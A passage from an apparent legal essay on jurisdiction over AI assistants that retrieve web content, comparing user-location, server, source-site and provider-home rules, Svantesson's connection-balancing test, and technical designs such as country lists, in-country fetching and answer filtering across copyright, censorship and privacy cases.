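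Without an exception for human rights, the user's-location rule gives the worst result here. The other rules do better, but mostly by luck. The server's law helps only while the provider keeps its servers abroad. The source site's law helps if the journalists have fled the country, but not if they still publish from inside it. The provider's home law helps if the provider is American, but if the provider were based in the censoring country, that law would stop the assistant from sharing the journalists' work with users anywhere.

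Johnson and Post would have let states restrict online communication only for "vital and localized" interests. A government that bans news of a protest will insist that public order is vital, so a court needs a standard the government does not write for itself. International human rights law provides one, although judges will disagree about how it applies to cases such as a ban on insulting the president.

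Whichever rule governs the provider, the government can still imprison the dissident for asking. Users could even wrongly assume that a rule protecting the company also protects them.

#### The agent on the user's device

When an agent works through the user's own browser, the user's machine requests the page, so the user and server rules select the same law if the server rule means the machine that fetches the page. But the browser may send the page to Virginia, where the model reads it and writes the answer. A server rule would therefore have to specify which of the two machines it means.

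If the user runs an open model on the device, only the request for the page has to leave Amsterdam. There is then almost no basis for applying the provider's home law, because no company runs the service. Whoever published the model months earlier never handled the question or the page.

### Weighing the connections instead

Some scholars would drop the search for a decisive link. Dan Svantesson, a law professor at Bond University in Australia, thinks lawyers rely on territory more from habit than from any clear and accepted principle, according to the summary of Svantesson, in *Solving the Internet Jurisdiction Puzzle*. Svantesson (2015), in *Reforming Jurisdiction*, proposes that a state which has no international duty to act may exercise jurisdiction only if three conditions are met:

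1. The matter has a substantial connection with the state.
2. The state has a legitimate interest in it.
3. Exercising jurisdiction is reasonable, given the balance between that interest and other interests.

The Netherlands would meet all three conditions if it limited long quotations of the diary for users in Amsterdam. The reader is in the Netherlands, where the copyright is still in force, and Belgians would lose nothing. A Dutch order to remove the quotations worldwide would fail the third condition, because readers in Belgium are entitled to them. Belgium's connection through the server is slight, and it has no obvious interest in what an assistant tells somebody in Amsterdam. The test can also account for the surgeon in Munich, whom all four simple rules leave out.

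Svantesson acknowledges that these principles are not new. Ryngaert (2015) makes the same point in his title, *An Urgent Suggestion to Pour Old Wine into New Bottles*. Another reply, *Private International Law Perspective* (2015), expresses sympathy for the idea that the traditional tests are "mere proxies" for substantial connections and legitimate interests, and describes the Microsoft email dispute as a good example of why the law needs reform.

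A balancing test would be of little use to a provider whose software had to apply it to each answer in seconds. But a legislature could apply the test once, to decide that the user's location should normally govern and what the exceptions should be, and the provider would then follow the resulting rule.

Svantesson has also proposed "market sovereignty", under which a state's claim to regulate extends as far as its power to take "market destroying measures". The EU could shut a provider out of a market of roughly 450 million people, so it would have a strong claim to regulate what the provider tells them. This matches how regulators secure compliance in practice. It would also give states with large markets more authority than states with small ones, so an authoritarian government with many consumers would have broad authority.

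Berman (2025), writing about when courts should hear a case, asks whether a community is involved enough in a dispute to take control of it without unduly encroaching on others. For the diary, this again favors letting the Netherlands control only the answers given to Dutch readers. The test may be more useful for an assistant with no obvious home country, such as an open-source one run by volunteers in six countries.

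### What a provider could build

The user's-location rule handles the hard cases best if it includes a defense for reasonable mistakes and an exception for human rights. But it requires the provider to take the user's location into account. The provider could ignore the user's country under the server and provider rules, while under the source rule it would need to identify each publisher's country instead.

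#### Telling the source site where the user is

The provider could add the user's two-letter country code to each request, with a digital signature that the site can verify. The manuscripts site would refuse a request marked "NL" and accept one marked "BE", even if both came from the same Belgian server. Publishers could then decide which requests to accept, and the geoblock that assistants now bypass would work again.

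A country code would also reveal something about the user to the site. It reveals little about somebody in Germany who asks about the weather, but it could reveal much more about the only person in Iceland who looks up a particular clinic that afternoon. For the dissident, a log showing that somebody from a censored country read a banned article could be dangerous. Goldsmith and Volokh note that companies use location data to infer people's wealth and political beliefs, and that governments buy such data.

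Instead, a site could publish a machine-readable list of the countries where it blocks each page. The provider would check the user's country against the list on its own system, so the site would receive no information about the reader. The manuscripts site already shows visitors a list of permitted countries. This also suits cached pages, since the provider could store the list with the copy and update it separately.

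Both versions need millions of websites to adopt a common standard, and neither would help with sites that never update their software. They would also reproduce every block, including those that no law requires. The British user who wanted to repair a synthesizer would lose the American hobby forum again. A standard could reduce this problem by letting sites give the reason for a block.

#### Fetching from the user's country

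The provider could send the Dutch user's request from Rotterdam and the Belgian user's from Antwerp. Existing geoblocks would then work without changes to the websites, and each request would reveal only the user's country.

The provider would need machines in every country it serves. A single server for western Europe would not be enough, because the Netherlands and Belgium treat the diary differently. The provider would also need a separate cache for each country, or a Dutch user might receive a copy fetched for a Belgian. Small providers could rent connections from other companies, but those companies could then see which sites the assistant contacted.

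Accuracy would depend on two guesses instead of one, because the provider has to place the user in the right country and the website has to place the provider's server there too. Trimble notes that newer geoblocking tools no longer rely on IP addresses alone. A site that also checks GPS or nearby Wi-Fi networks might refuse a request from a data center even when the request's IP address is in the right country.

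This design is the most harmful for the dissident because the request would pass through the censor's network, which might block or record it. Police could also seize the local server.

#### Filtering the answer

A third option is to fetch the page from anywhere and adjust the answer to the user's country. A user in Antwerp would get long quotations from the diary, while a user in Amsterdam would get a short summary. The other two designs cannot do this because they only allow or block access to a page. The provider also never has to share the user's location.

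But the provider's system would have to detect that a passage comes from the diary, that Dutch copyright still covers it and that the draft copies more than an exception allows. For the accountant, it would have to find a judgment that the retrieved page may not mention. Models will sometimes get this wrong, and a company that can be fined only for showing too much will tend to set the filter too strictly.

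Location errors would add to the problem. If a provider answered ten million questions a day and placed 99% of its users in the right country, it would apply the wrong country's rules to about 100,000 answers a day. Most of those mistakes would make no difference, because most answers are lawful everywhere. The others would include wrongly denying a quotation to Belgian readers and showing one to Dutch readers who should not have received it.

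Filtering the answer also would not be a complete defense if the Fonds claimed that the provider had circumvented the geoblock to fetch the content. In *Geoblocking, Technical Standards and the Law*, Trimble (2016) predicted that states would first set minimum standards for geoblocking and then regulate the tools that get round it. The CJEU's demand for a "state of the art" block resembles the first step. If legislators take the second, a provider that filters its answers but ignores geoblocks might still be breaking the law.

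#### When a provider cannot separate countries

A provider that builds none of this may end up applying the strictest law to everyone. In December 1995 the Bavarian justice ministry threatened to prosecute CompuServe, an American online service, over discussion groups that broke German pornography law. CompuServe could not close them in Germany alone, so it closed them for customers worldwide. The Internet & Jurisdiction Policy Network warned in 2022 that many internet intermediaries still could not restrict content country by country.

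Large AI providers already estimate users' locations, so they have less excuse than CompuServe had. Their least intrusive option is probably to check a site's list of blocked countries privately and filter the answer only where a specific law or judgment requires it. A volunteer project could reasonably do less. Trimble warns that if the law requires too much of online publishers, the cost of complying will deter some of them from speaking at all. It would also deter some people from running free assistants.

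The dissident needs different treatment under any of these designs. The provider could ignore the censor's blocks, fetch the news from abroad and delete the record of the user's location. It would then be choosing which governments to disobey, and a company with employees in the censor's country might not dare to disobey that government.
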